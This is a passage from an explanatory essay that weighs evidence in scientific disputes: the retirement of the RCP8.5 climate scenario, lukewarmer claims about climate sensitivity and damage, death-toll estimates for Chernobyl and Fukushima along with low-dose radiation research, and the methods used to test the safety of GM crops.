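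Other climate scientists resisted. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that the head of the Breakthrough Institute had relied on the argument in a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts. That may be a fair complaint about the article, but it is irrelevant to how much coal the world will burn. Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate (2020) that he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", though he thought the change "not very substantive". Some researchers also pointed out, correctly, that cumulative emissions up to then had stayed close to RCP8.5. But the pathways differ little in their early years, and the dispute was about the coal boom that RCP8.5 projects for later in the century.

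Experts disagreed about the odds. In a survey that Hausfather described in 2019, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance, assuming no climate policy. A study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35 percent. In 2019, a researcher had respectable support for continuing to use the scenario as a high case, but not for calling it the expected outcome.

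### The retirement of RCP8.5

In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which will feed into the next IPCC report, published its new set. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the emissions in the successor to RCP8.5 "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, call plausibility a subjective judgment, and decline to assign probabilities.

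In their replacement, called High, governments roll back existing climate policies and clean energy stops getting cheaper. They say explicitly that this scenario is not business as usual. It still requires more fossil fuel than the known reserves, though less than the estimated resources.

The paper also gives up the most hopeful future. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that some overshoot of 1.5 degrees "seems unavoidable", meaning that warming will pass that level even if later removal of carbon dioxide brings it back down. Chris Smith, one of the co-authors, said it was "now not possible" to limit warming to 1.5 degrees in the short or medium term. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives the results of the finished set:

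| Warming by 2100 (°C above pre-industrial) | Previous scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Highest | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Under the new medium scenario, which extends present policies, warming reaches 2.9 degrees in 2100. This is a central estimate, and the same emissions could produce much more warming if the climate is more sensitive. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the IAMC consortium of modelling teams, notes that warming above 4 degrees by 2100 remains possible under the High scenario.

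### Three readings of the same paper

In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) treats the paper as an admission of a long-standing error and calls it the most significant development in climate research in decades. He says that tens of thousands of studies, along with government rules and headlines, rest on "a foundation of sand". He quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former IPCC co-chair, and Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, that it was "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway. The quotation is good evidence that even leading scientists misused the scenario, and that the misuse continued after the criticism in *Nature*.

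Pielke says the old scenarios describe "impossible futures", whereas Van Vuuren and colleagues called them only implausible. His count of papers also mixes studies that required a likely scenario with studies that required only a hot one. He argues that the new High scenario is too high as well, since its forcing of 6.7 watts per square metre exceeds the plausible limit of about 6 that he, Matt Burgess and Justin Ritchie found in 2022.

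Schmidt, in RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), calls this a fantasy version of a routine update. Modellers have replaced their scenarios in every round, partly because each set has to start from up-to-date measurements. Hansen's scenarios started from 1984, and the new ones will start from 2023. He adds that high scenarios have legitimate uses. In the last IPCC report, scientists described a world at 4 degrees by averaging models that had reached that temperature, and in practice enough models reached it only under the highest scenario.

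Another of Schmidt's examples is weaker. The Greenland ice sheet melted too slowly in models even under RCP8.5, so he suggests that an exaggerated forcing might give a more realistic result. Two errors would then be cancelling out, like the ones that made Mitchell's 1970 projection look so accurate. Schmidt concedes that consultants and banks treated the scenarios as predictions, and that planners often assumed one pathway was the most likely future.

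He is right that the update was planned years in advance, but its content was unusual. According to Hausfather's explainer, the highest scenarios in the previous three IPCC cycles all produced between 4.6 and 4.9 degrees of warming, and this is the first time in four generations of scenarios that the highest one has come down.

President Trump interpreted the paper in a third way. On 16 May 2026 he posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, published by the website Carbon Brief three days later, point out that the IPCC neither produces nor owns the scenarios and had published nothing that called them wrong. They add that a scenario is not a prediction, so it cannot be wrong in the way a prediction can. This answers Trump but, as the factcheck acknowledges, it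 does not excuse the researchers who had called RCP8.5 business as usual.

Trump's own administration had been more accurate a year earlier. A May 2025 executive order called RCP8.5 a worst case that needed more coal than the recoverable reserves, and said that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had made that argument. The journalist Andrew Revkin shared a response to Trump's post in which Burgess credited Ritchie with it.

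### The forecast that defeats itself

A warning can fail to come true because people listened to it. If engineers say that a dam will burst and the owners repair it, the dam stands and the engineers look like alarmists. Andrew King, another co-author of the 2026 paper, defends the retired scenario this way. *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill 2026) quotes him as saying, "We have averted the worst climate future once thought possible."

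Anyone whose warning did not come true can make that defence, so it needs evidence that the danger was likely without the action and that the action was big enough to remove it. The ozone layer is a clear example. Chemists warned from 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and their concentrations stopped rising within about a decade. The treaty is also one reason Hansen's Scenario B overestimated forcing.

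Carbon dioxide is a harder case. Pielke rejects falling renewable costs and climate policy as the reasons the high scenarios became implausible. He doesn't yet give his argument in this post, but his earlier work suggests one. In 2021 he, Burgess and others found that the IPCC's baseline scenarios had overestimated emissions partly because economies grew more slowly than the modellers expected. If the coal boom in the high scenarios was never likely, its absence is not evidence that anyone prevented it.

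Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, accept much of this but try to estimate how much policy and technology have reduced expected warming. They agree that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, even without climate policy. The average no-policy scenario warmed by about 3.5 degrees, compared with 4.5 under RCP8.5. They put the present path at 2.8, using a preliminary version of the medium scenario. So policy and technology have removed about 0.7 degrees of expected warming. The other 1.0 degree of the gap between RCP8.5 and the present path comes from using an extreme scenario for comparison. They stress that nobody can know the true baseline.

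Other estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement support the 3.5-degree figure. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5 degrees of warming, and Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' policies, expected 3.6. Climate Action Tracker now expects 2.6 degrees under current policies.

Policy may not account for all of the 0.7. Schmidt lists fracking among the surprises since the 1980s, and cheap gas displaced a lot of American coal. Hausfather and colleagues reply that policy helped make solar power cheap, through American research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. Pielke is therefore right about most of the gap between RCP8.5 and the present path, but his objection is much weaker against the smaller claim that policy helped to lower a more realistic forecast.

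### Lukewarmers on climate sensitivity

A lukewarmer accepts that humans warm the climate but expects the warming or its harm to be modest. Matt Ridley, a British science writer and former member of the House of Lords, has called himself one, and Michaels co-wrote *Lukewarming*. Curry and Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, are often grouped with them, but their claims differ. Lomborg used the IPCC's middle projection of about 2.6 degrees by 2100 in *Cool It* (2007), and his argument is about the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it. Ridley, Michaels and Curry also argued that the climate is less sensitive to carbon dioxide than the IPCC estimates.

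Ridley told *Wall Street Journal* readers in December 2012 that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.6 to 1.7 degrees. He relied on Nic Lewis, a retired British financier who publishes on climate statistics. Lewis and Curry later refined the method, which uses measurements since the nineteenth century and needs no climate model:

sensitivity = 3.8 × warming / (change in forcing − change in heat uptake)

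The 3.8 is their figure for the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Heat uptake is the extra energy still flowing into the planet, mainly the oceans, which has yet to show up as surface warming. Their 2018 paper uses warming of about 0.8 degrees, a forcing change of about 2.5 watts and a change in heat uptake of about 0.5. That gives 3.8 × 0.8 / (2.5 − 0.5), or about 1.5 degrees. With a temperature record that covers the Arctic better, they got about 1.7.

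The method is sound, but its result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Nobody knows precisely how much aerosol pollution has cooled the planet, and if forcing had risen by only 2.0 watts per square metre, the same calculation would give a sensitivity of 2.0 degrees. The pattern of warming also affects the result. The eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly, and low cloud over cool water reflects sunlight. Most researchers expect those waters to catch up and the cloud to thin, which would mean that sensitivity measured from the past century understates the eventual warming.

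The lukewarmers' position gained support for a while. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range from 2 degrees to 1.5 and gave no best estimate, because studies like Lewis's disagreed with the models. In 2021, after adding evidence from ice ages, past warm periods and cloud physics, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 degrees, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. Ridley's figure is now below even the wider range. Lewis published a new estimate in 2022 that combined the same kinds of evidence, and his central value rose to about 2.2 degrees.

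High estimates deserve the same scrutiny as low ones. Hansen and colleagues proposed 4.8 degrees in 2023, which is above the likely range but within the very likely range.

Low estimates of climate sensitivity have also matched measured temperatures poorly. In 2002, Michaels and three colleagues projected that the world would warm by 1.0 to 3.0 degrees between 1990 and 2100, with a central value of 1.8. The central value averages 0.16 degrees per decade, well below the rate measured over the past 30 years. In 2013, Curry and Marcia Wyatt published a theory of natural climate cycles. Wyatt said it implied that the pause in warming could extend into the 2030s, but the record temperatures of 2015, 2016, 2023 and 2024 have ruled that out.

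### Lukewarmers on damage

Lomborg's argument about harm is easier to defend, because economists disagree widely about how much harm warming will do. In *False Alarm* (2020) he wrote that the average person in 2100 would be 450 percent as rich as today without climate change and 434 percent as rich with it, a loss of under 4 percent. He drew on Nordhaus, whose model had 3 degrees of warming reducing world output by about 2 percent in its 2016 version and about 3 percent in its 2023 version.

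Many other estimates are higher. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner reviewed the literature in 2017 and put the loss from 3 degrees at 7 to 8 percent, or 9 to 10 with catastrophic risks included. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig argued in 2024 that 1 degree costs 12 percent. High estimates have had errors too. Researchers in Potsdam projected in a 2024 *Nature* paper that incomes would be 19 percent lower by mid-century, but they withdrew the paper in December 2025 after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result. The IPCC said in 2022 that the estimates varied too much to support a robust range.

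So Lomborg's estimate is at the low end of a wide range, and he states it with more confidence than the evidence allows. An average loss of world output also captures little of the harm to poor countries near the equator or to coral reefs. Hausfather, Peters and Forster add that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risks at a given level of warming. Damage that researchers once expected only at 4 degrees may therefore occur at lower warming, even though the emissions assumed in RCP8.5 will not happen.

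Ridley went further than Lomborg, writing in the *Spectator* in 2013 that climate change would probably do more good than harm for most of the century. He cited the economist Richard Tol, but only one estimate in Tol's 2009 survey, Tol's own, found a large net benefit. The survey also contained errors that the journal corrected in 2014. The claim of a long period of net benefit has not held up, but there is good evidence for one of the benefits Ridley emphasised. Satellites show that much of the planet's vegetated land has become greener, and a large 2016 study attributed most of that to carbon dioxide.

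Other lukewarmer arguments have become mainstream. Lomborg argued in 2001 that solar power would get cheap enough to displace fossil fuels during the century and that the highest emission paths were therefore unlikely. Van Vuuren and colleagues now list the cost of renewables first among their reasons for dropping those paths. The World Meteorological Organization found in 2021 that deaths from weather disasters had fallen almost threefold in fifty years while recorded disasters had risen fivefold, which supports Lomborg's emphasis on wealth, warning systems and adaptation.

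### How opponents treated them

Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) drew three complaints to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, a state body that judges research misconduct. In January 2003 the committees ruled that the book was objectively scientifically dishonest. They cleared Lomborg of intentional dishonesty and gross negligence because he might have lacked expertise in the subject. The ruling relied heavily on hostile reviews in *Scientific American*.

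That December the Danish science ministry overturned the decision and sent the case back, finding that the committees had not shown where the book was dishonest. In March 2004 the committees declined to reopen it. The ministry did not find that Lomborg's statistics were right. His critics have misreported the episode by quoting the ruling without the reversal, and his supporters by treating the reversal as an endorsement of the book.

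In the other case, the Democratic congressman Raúl Grijalva wrote to seven universities in February 2015 about seven academics who had testified on climate, including Curry, Lindzen and Pielke. Days earlier, the press had reported that the solar physicist Willie Soon had failed to disclose funding from energy companies. Grijalva asked for the academics' sources of funding, drafts of their testimony and correspondence about it. The American Meteorological Society objected that the letters could intimidate researchers, and Grijalva conceded that the request for correspondence had been an overreach. Joe Barton, a Republican committee chairman, had made comparable demands of Michael Mann in 2005, and scientific societies protested then too.

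Asking about money is reasonable, and sometimes the suspicion is correct. Michaels told CNN in 2010 that perhaps 40 percent of his funding came from the oil industry, and Ridley's family estate earned income from coal mining, which he disclosed. Pielke, by contrast, accepted the IPCC's account of warming and supported a carbon tax, and no fossil fuel payments to him came to light. He drew Grijalva's attention because of a dispute over his finding that disaster losses, adjusted for growth in wealth and population, showed no trend that researchers could attribute to climate change. The IPCC had reached nearly the same conclusion in a 2012 report, adding that a role for climate change could not be excluded.

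After Grijalva's letter, Pielke said he was no longer starting new climate research. He later returned to the field, and his work included the emissions scenarios.

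## Death tolls from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the charge of radiophobia

Estimates of how many people Chernobyl killed differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, while economists' estimates of the damage from warming differ only several-fold. In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation. In 2009 the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two Belarusian colleagues put the toll at 985,000. Some of the gap comes from bad evidence, but much of it is because the estimates cover different people and use different methods.

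### Counting deaths and calculating them

Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for how harmful each kind of radiation is. The average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year, half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Several sieverts within a few hours can kill a person in weeks through acute radiation sickness. Lower doses cause no immediate illness but may lead to cancer many years later. A higher dose makes such a cancer more likely, not more severe, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. Doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other.

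Doctors can count the deaths from radiation sickness. It struck 134 plant workers and firefighters at Chernobyl, and 28 of them died in 1986. WHO's press release *Chernobyl* (2005) gives a total of fewer than 50 deaths by mid-2005, including rescue workers who died as late as 2004. That total may be too high, because UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation, later found that most deaths among the survivors after 1986 had causes not usually linked to radiation.

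Thyroid cancers caused by the accident are harder to count, because nobody can say which child's cancer came from it. But the disease is so rare in children that a large increase stands out. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005 there had been about 4,000 cases, mainly in people who were children or adolescents in 1986. According to EHS Today's *New Report Pegs Eventual Chernobyl Toll at 4,000 Deaths*, at least nine children had died, and almost 99 percent of patients survived.

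For other cancers, researchers can only calculate. Under the linear no-threshold model, the sum is:

expected deaths = collective dose × risk of fatal cancer per sievert

The collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, measured in person-sieverts. If a million people each receive 10 millisieverts, the collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, the model predicts 500 deaths. About 200,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra 500.

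Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll* estimates 40,000 deaths by multiplying UNSCEAR's collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts by a risk of 10 percent per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most governments follow, uses a risk of about 5 percent per sievert, because it halves the figure for doses that are low or spread over time. At that risk, the same collective dose gives about 20,000 deaths.

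### The Chernobyl estimates

The best-known estimate came from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies, including WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the governments of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. In a September 2005 press release, WHO announced that up to 4,000 people "could eventually die of radiation exposure". The figure covered only about 600,000 people: the workers who cleaned up the site in 1986 and 1987, the evacuees, and residents of the most contaminated districts. The opening of the press release left out that limit. In its report, the Chernobyl Forum (2005) projected "up to several thousand" fatal cancers on top of perhaps 100,000 that these people would suffer anyway, and called the projections highly uncertain.

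WHO's full 2006 health report added about 5,000 deaths among millions of people in less contaminated parts of the three countries, for a total of about 9,000. That same year, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer extended the estimate to about 570 million people across Europe. They predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000.

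Fairlie and Sumner (2006) extended the estimate to the whole world in *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*. They calculated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths, depending on whether the risk of death is taken as 5 or 10 percent per sievert. Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament, commissioned and financed the report as a reply to the UN agencies, but it used the same method as the official estimates.

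Yablokov and his colleagues instead compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions of the former Soviet Union, attributed the difference to radiation, and extended the result to other countries. They argued that the official dose estimates were too unreliable to use. But death rates were also changing for other reasons. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about seven years between 1987 and 1994, as the Soviet economy collapsed and heavy drinking increased. If these changes affected the more contaminated regions even modestly more, the comparison could produce a large false toll.

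| Estimate | People covered | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, to mid-2005 | Mostly rescue workers | Individual cases | Fewer than 50 |
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 most exposed | Dose × risk | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO report of 2006 | The same, plus other contaminated districts | Dose × risk | About 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | Europe, to 2065 | Dose × risk | About 16,000 |
| Fairlie and Sumner | World | Dose × risk | 30,000 to 60,000 |
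| Yablokov and colleagues | World, to 2004 | Regional death rates | 985,000 |

Reviewers rejected Yablokov's book. Monty Charles, a British radiation physicist, wrote in *Radiation Protection Dosimetry* that it gave many figures with little explanation or critical evaluation. Mikhail Balonov, who had been scientific secretary of the Chernobyl Forum and so had a stake in the argument, wrote that it would mislead non-specialist readers. The New York Academy of Sciences, which published the English translation in its *Annals*, said it had not commissioned the work and that publication did not validate its claims. Campaigners went on citing the figure, and in 2011 it became part of George Monbiot's dispute with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott.

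The calculated tolls in the table differ mostly because the larger ones include more people at smaller doses. Spread over about 500 million Europeans, 400,000 person-sieverts is 0.8 millisieverts each, about what the average American receives in seven weeks. ICRP advises against calculating deaths from such tiny doses to huge populations, and in 2008 UNSCEAR declined to project a toll because the uncertainty was too great. Supporters of the larger figures can fairly reply that uncertainty about the number of deaths doesn't make it zero. If the linear model is right, Chernobyl will kill thousands of people outside the contaminated districts without anyone knowing it was the cause. If doses below 10 millisieverts do no harm, almost none of those deaths will occur.

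### What low doses do

Studies of the population around Chernobyl cannot settle this. *Cancers after Chornobyl* followed a Ukrainian group that began with 360,700 people in contaminated areas, who received an average external dose of 22.4 millisieverts. It found 450 thyroid cancers by 2016, against 347.5 expected, but no overall excess of solid cancers (those that form tumours, unlike leukaemia). The linear model would predict only about 400 extra deaths over the lifetimes of the original group, which would be hard to detect among the 26,979 cancers the registry recorded. *Cancer Incidence of Finnish Sami* reports that Finnish researchers compared cancer rates among two million people in areas with different amounts of fallout and found no effect. Most of the doses there were well under 1 millisievert, so the result isn't evidence for a threshold either.

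Nuclear workers offer a better test because they wore badges that recorded their doses. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) covers 309,932 of them in France, Britain and the United States, as part of the INWORKS project. By the end of follow-up, 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray (90 percent confidence interval 27 to 77 percent). For the gamma rays these workers mostly received, a gray is equivalent to a sievert. Few workers received a dose close to a gray, and at the average dose of about 20 milligrays the increase is about 1 percent.

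The extra risk was also visible at low doses. For doses up to 100 milligrays, the increase was 112 percent per gray, and the interval (45 to 180 percent) excluded zero. Below 20 milligrays, the interval ran from a decrease of 133 percent to an increase of 406 percent, so the study provides almost no information about doses that small.

An effect of 1 percent could easily come from something else, such as smoking. Richardson and colleagues had no smoking records, so they repeated the analysis without lung cancer, and the increase fell only slightly, to 46 percent per gray. They found little sign of a link between dose and chronic lung disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause. These checks make smoking an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out every other difference between workers with high and low doses.

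Critics of the linear model prefer the study of about 85,000 survivors of the atomic bombs. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power advocate, points out in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient* that recent analyses of the survivors show an upward curve, with risk rising more steeply at high doses than at low ones. A straight line drawn from the high doses would then overstate the risk of low ones. But in INWORKS, the curve bends slightly the other way. An upward curve also doesn't imply a threshold, since the risk can be small at low doses without reaching zero.

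The two studies nevertheless give similar average risks. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* lists an increase of 44 percent per gray among the survivors and 52 percent among the workers. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018), which covered only British workers, found a lower increase of 28 percent per sievert, still clearly above zero.

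The evidence for hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people, is much weaker. According to *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, people near Misasa, a Japanese spa famous for its radon, had unusually low cancer death rates. A later study in the same area found no difference between people in high-radon and low-radon houses.

### The American move against the rule

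In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis".

A review by Idaho National Laboratory that July supported the critics. According to Reason, it concluded that studies had generally not shown significant harm below 100 millisieverts at low dose rates, and suggested raising the public limit from 1 to 5 millisieverts a year. The INWORKS result for doses up to 100 milligrays contradicts the review's conclusion about harm.

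The commission kept the model anyway, finding in its proposed rule of July 2026 that no alternative had enough scientific support to replace it. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 millisieverts. The main dose limits would stay at 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public, though operators could apply for exceptions. The rule would drop ALARA because, the NRC said, inspectors and companies had come to treat any possible dose reduction as compulsory.

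Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes both sides. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 and another rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said that companies would lose the incentive to maintain practices that had protected people. Nieh also said that the reforms responded to urgent demand for electricity. That is a reason to check the commission's argument carefully, but its main scientific finding went against what the White House wanted.

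The commission estimates in its draft analysis that the change would save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year, which looks small for a rule that critics accuse of stalling nuclear power. Nieh expects the change to help designers of new small reactors, whose future savings are hard to estimate.

### Fukushima

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness from the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima. UNSCEAR reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation, and that it did not expect a detectable rise in cancer later. Even in the evacuated communities, the average first-year dose was below 10 millisieverts.

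In 2012, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University did the linear sum for Fukushima, using a computer model of how the fallout spread around the world. They calculated about 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. This is consistent with UNSCEAR's finding, because 130 deaths among the millions of people exposed would be impossible to detect.

In 2018 Japan's government accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer qualified for compensation as a radiation illness. He was in his fifties, had worked at nuclear plants for decades, and had received about 195 millisieverts, part of it after the Fukushima accident. Under Japanese rules, workers with lung cancer qualify if they received more than 100 millisieverts and at least five years have passed since exposure, so the decision does not establish that radiation caused his cancer. By the INWORKS estimate for solid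 cancers, his dose raised his risk by about 10 percent, which implies roughly a one in eleven chance that radiation was the cause.

The Fukushima evacuation killed far more people than the radiation is known to have killed. More than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the first days of the evacuation, some after hours on buses without medical care. Local panels have since certified more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture as "disaster-related", most among old people. Some of these deaths would have happened without the nuclear accident, because the panels also count the effects of the earthquake and tsunami. But the tsunami did more damage in the neighbouring prefectures of Miyagi and Iwate, where the panels certified only about 930 and 470 deaths.

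Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, whose work opponents of nuclear power often cite, calculated that the Fukushima evacuation prevented at most 245 radiation deaths. A British team led by Philip Thomas concluded in 2017 that the dose avoided did not justify relocating anyone permanently. Officials in March 2011 had to decide without knowing how much radiation would escape, so the first evacuation is easier to defend than keeping people away for years.

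The dispute over thyroid cancer is harder for outsiders to judge. From October 2011, Fukushima prefecture offered ultrasound scans to everyone who was 18 or under at the time of the accident. The first round, of about 300,000 people, found 116 confirmed or suspected cancers. Toshihide Tsuda, an epidemiologist at Okayama University, reported in 2015 that the rate in one district was about 50 times the national rate.

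The national rate of thyroid cancer comes mostly from patients who went to a doctor with a lump, while ultrasound finds tumours that would never have caused symptoms. After South Korea began widespread screening, diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, but deaths from the disease did not change. Scans of 4,365 young people in three Japanese prefectures far from Fukushima found one cancer. That rate is broadly similar to Fukushima's, though one case is too few for a reliable comparison. The Fukushima cancers also appeared sooner than those after Chernobyl, and were at first mostly in teenagers rather than in the youngest children, who suffered most after Chernobyl.

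UNSCEAR concluded that screening explained the increase. But surgeons in Fukushima reported that most of the tumours they removed had already spread to lymph nodes, so not all were trivial. Overdiagnosis still looks like the better explanation for most cases. If so, concern about radiation led to unnecessary operations on some healthy teenagers.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Every large source of electricity kills people, so a fair comparison divides the deaths by the electricity produced. The website Our World in Data publishes the most widely used figures, in deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Its figure for nuclear power includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, nearly all caused by the evacuation. In the other nuclear rows below, a larger Chernobyl toll replaces the 433, and the total is divided by the roughly 100,000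 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Solar | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, published figure | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 16,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.18 |
| Nuclear, 60,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.62 |
| Nuclear, 985,000 Chernobyl deaths | 9.9 |

Nuclear power is safer than gas even on the highest linear estimate. Yablokov's figure would make it more dangerous than gas, though still safer than coal. These figures leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as climate damage from fossil fuels and the spread of nuclear weapons.

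Most of the deaths in the coal row are also calculated. Researchers multiply a small extra risk from air pollution by millions of people, much as Fairlie and Sumner did for radiation. Estimates of the deaths caused by closing reactors use the same kind of calculation. A supporter of nuclear power who counts only 50 deaths at Chernobyl but accepts the full calculated toll for coal is applying two standards, as is an opponent who does the reverse.

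### Radiophobia and the charge of denial

Soviet officials promoted the term "radiophobia" while they were also hiding evidence. Yablokov's book quotes July 1987 instructions for military doctors not to mention work at Chernobyl on the certificates of clean-up workers who had not suffered radiation sickness. A worker's illness could therefore be blamed on fear of radiation while his records omitted his exposure.

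Foreign experts then made a serious mistake about thyroid cancer. In 1991 an international project organised by the IAEA found no health disorders that it could attribute directly to radiation. The next year, Belarusian doctors reported in *Nature* a sharp rise in childhood thyroid cancer. Several scientists, including the project's chairman, replied that more careful searching might explain the rise, but the doctors were right. More careful searching probably does explain the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses after Fukushima, where the doses were far lower and nearly everyone had a scan, but the earlier mistake gives residents a good reason to distrust that explanation.

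The evidence that fear and upheaval did harm is strong. The Chernobyl Forum called mental health the largest public health problem caused by the accident. Evelyn Bromet, an American psychiatric epidemiologist, and colleagues reviewed 25 years of studies and found that exposed groups had two to four times the usual rates of depression, anxiety and stress disorders. In Estonia, researchers followed 4,742 men who had worked on the clean-up. By 1993 they had found no clear rise in cancer, but 28 of the 144 deaths were suicides, about 50 percent more than expected. In the first survey of adults from Fukushima's evacuation zone, 14.6 percent showed severe distress, compared with about 3 percent of Japanese adults generally.

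Those figures do not show that the fear was irrational. The authorities moved some 346,000 people after Chernobyl, and UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* attributes much of the trauma to losing homes and neighbours, and to the stigma of being an "exposed person". People who went through that had reason to be depressed whatever they believed about radiation. The charge of radiophobia fits better where people acted on fears that the doses did not justify, as with the abortions in western Europe in 1986.

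Opponents of nuclear power attribute low official tolls to the influence of the IAEA, whose statute requires it to promote nuclear energy. Under a 1959 agreement, WHO must consult the IAEA on subjects of common interest, which campaigners describe as a gag. That is hard to reconcile with what WHO and its researchers have published. WHO's own report more than doubled the joint figure of 4,000. Researchers at its cancer agency published the estimate of 16,000 and later helped to run INWORKS, which found a higher risk per unit of dose than the one used to set current safety rules.

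## Safety studies and field data on genetically modified crops

Both sides in the nuclear dispute accept that a large dose of radiation kills, and they argue about small doses. The two sides in the dispute over GM crops lack even that much common ground. Their dispute also mixes three claims that need different evidence: that eating GM food is harmful, that growing the crops damages the environment, and that the technology gives a few companies control of the seed supply. A campaigner who is wrong about food safety may still be right about the seed supply.

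Nearly all GM crops are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. A farmer can therefore spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects. By 2017 farmers were planting GM crops on about 190 million hectares.

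### How researchers test GM food

Before any animal eats a new GM crop, the company developing it compares the crop's nutrients and natural toxins with those of its closest non-GM relative. It also tests whether the new protein is toxic or could cause allergic reactions. These checks have caught at least one danger. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soya, and researchers at the University of Nebraska found that antibodies from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the beans. Pioneer dropped the crop before selling any.

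Researchers use feeding studies to look for anything those checks missed. In a typical 90-day study, young rats eat a diet that is 11 or 33 percent GM maize, and a control group eats a diet with the same proportion of a related non-GM maize. The diets have equal protein and calories. Researchers weigh the rats every week, analyse blood and urine, then kill the animals and examine their organs. In a study of GM soya that EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, assessed in 2024, each group had 16 rats of each sex.

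A 90-day feeding study covers about an eighth of a rat's life, which is long enough to reveal many kinds of poisoning but too short for most cancers to develop. A two-year study gives cancers time to develop, but some rats would get cancer anyway, so it needs bigger groups to detect an increase. International guidelines recommend at least 50 rats of each sex per group in a cancer study.

Toxicologists usually test a chemical at many times the dose people receive, so that they can detect a weak effect using few animals. They cannot do this with maize, because a rat that ate little else would become malnourished whether or not the maize was GM. A feeding study that finds no difference can therefore rule out large effects but not small ones.

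### Pusztai's potatoes

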